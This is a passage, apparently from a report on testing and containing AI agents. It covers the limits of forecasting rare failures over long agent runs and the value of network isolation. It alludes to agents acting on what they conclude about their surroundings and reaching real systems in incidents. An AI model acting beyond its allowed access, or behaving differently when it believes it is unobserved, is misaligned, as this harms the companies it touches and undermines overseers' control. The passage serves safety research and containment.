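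Forecasts of rare answers fill part of this gap, but mostly for single answers to questions like those in the test. The runs in Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to long exchanges by multiplying the weights from every step and simulating the user's replies. They have not tested this, and the product of so many weights can become as unstable as it does in long driving scenarios.

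Limits that do not depend on the model's behaviour carry over best to general-purpose models. An agent on a properly isolated network cannot reach a real company, whatever it concludes about its surroundings, and engineers can check the isolation by conventional means before each run. However, many useful agents need access to real systems, and for these agents such limits can only reduce what a failure could damage.
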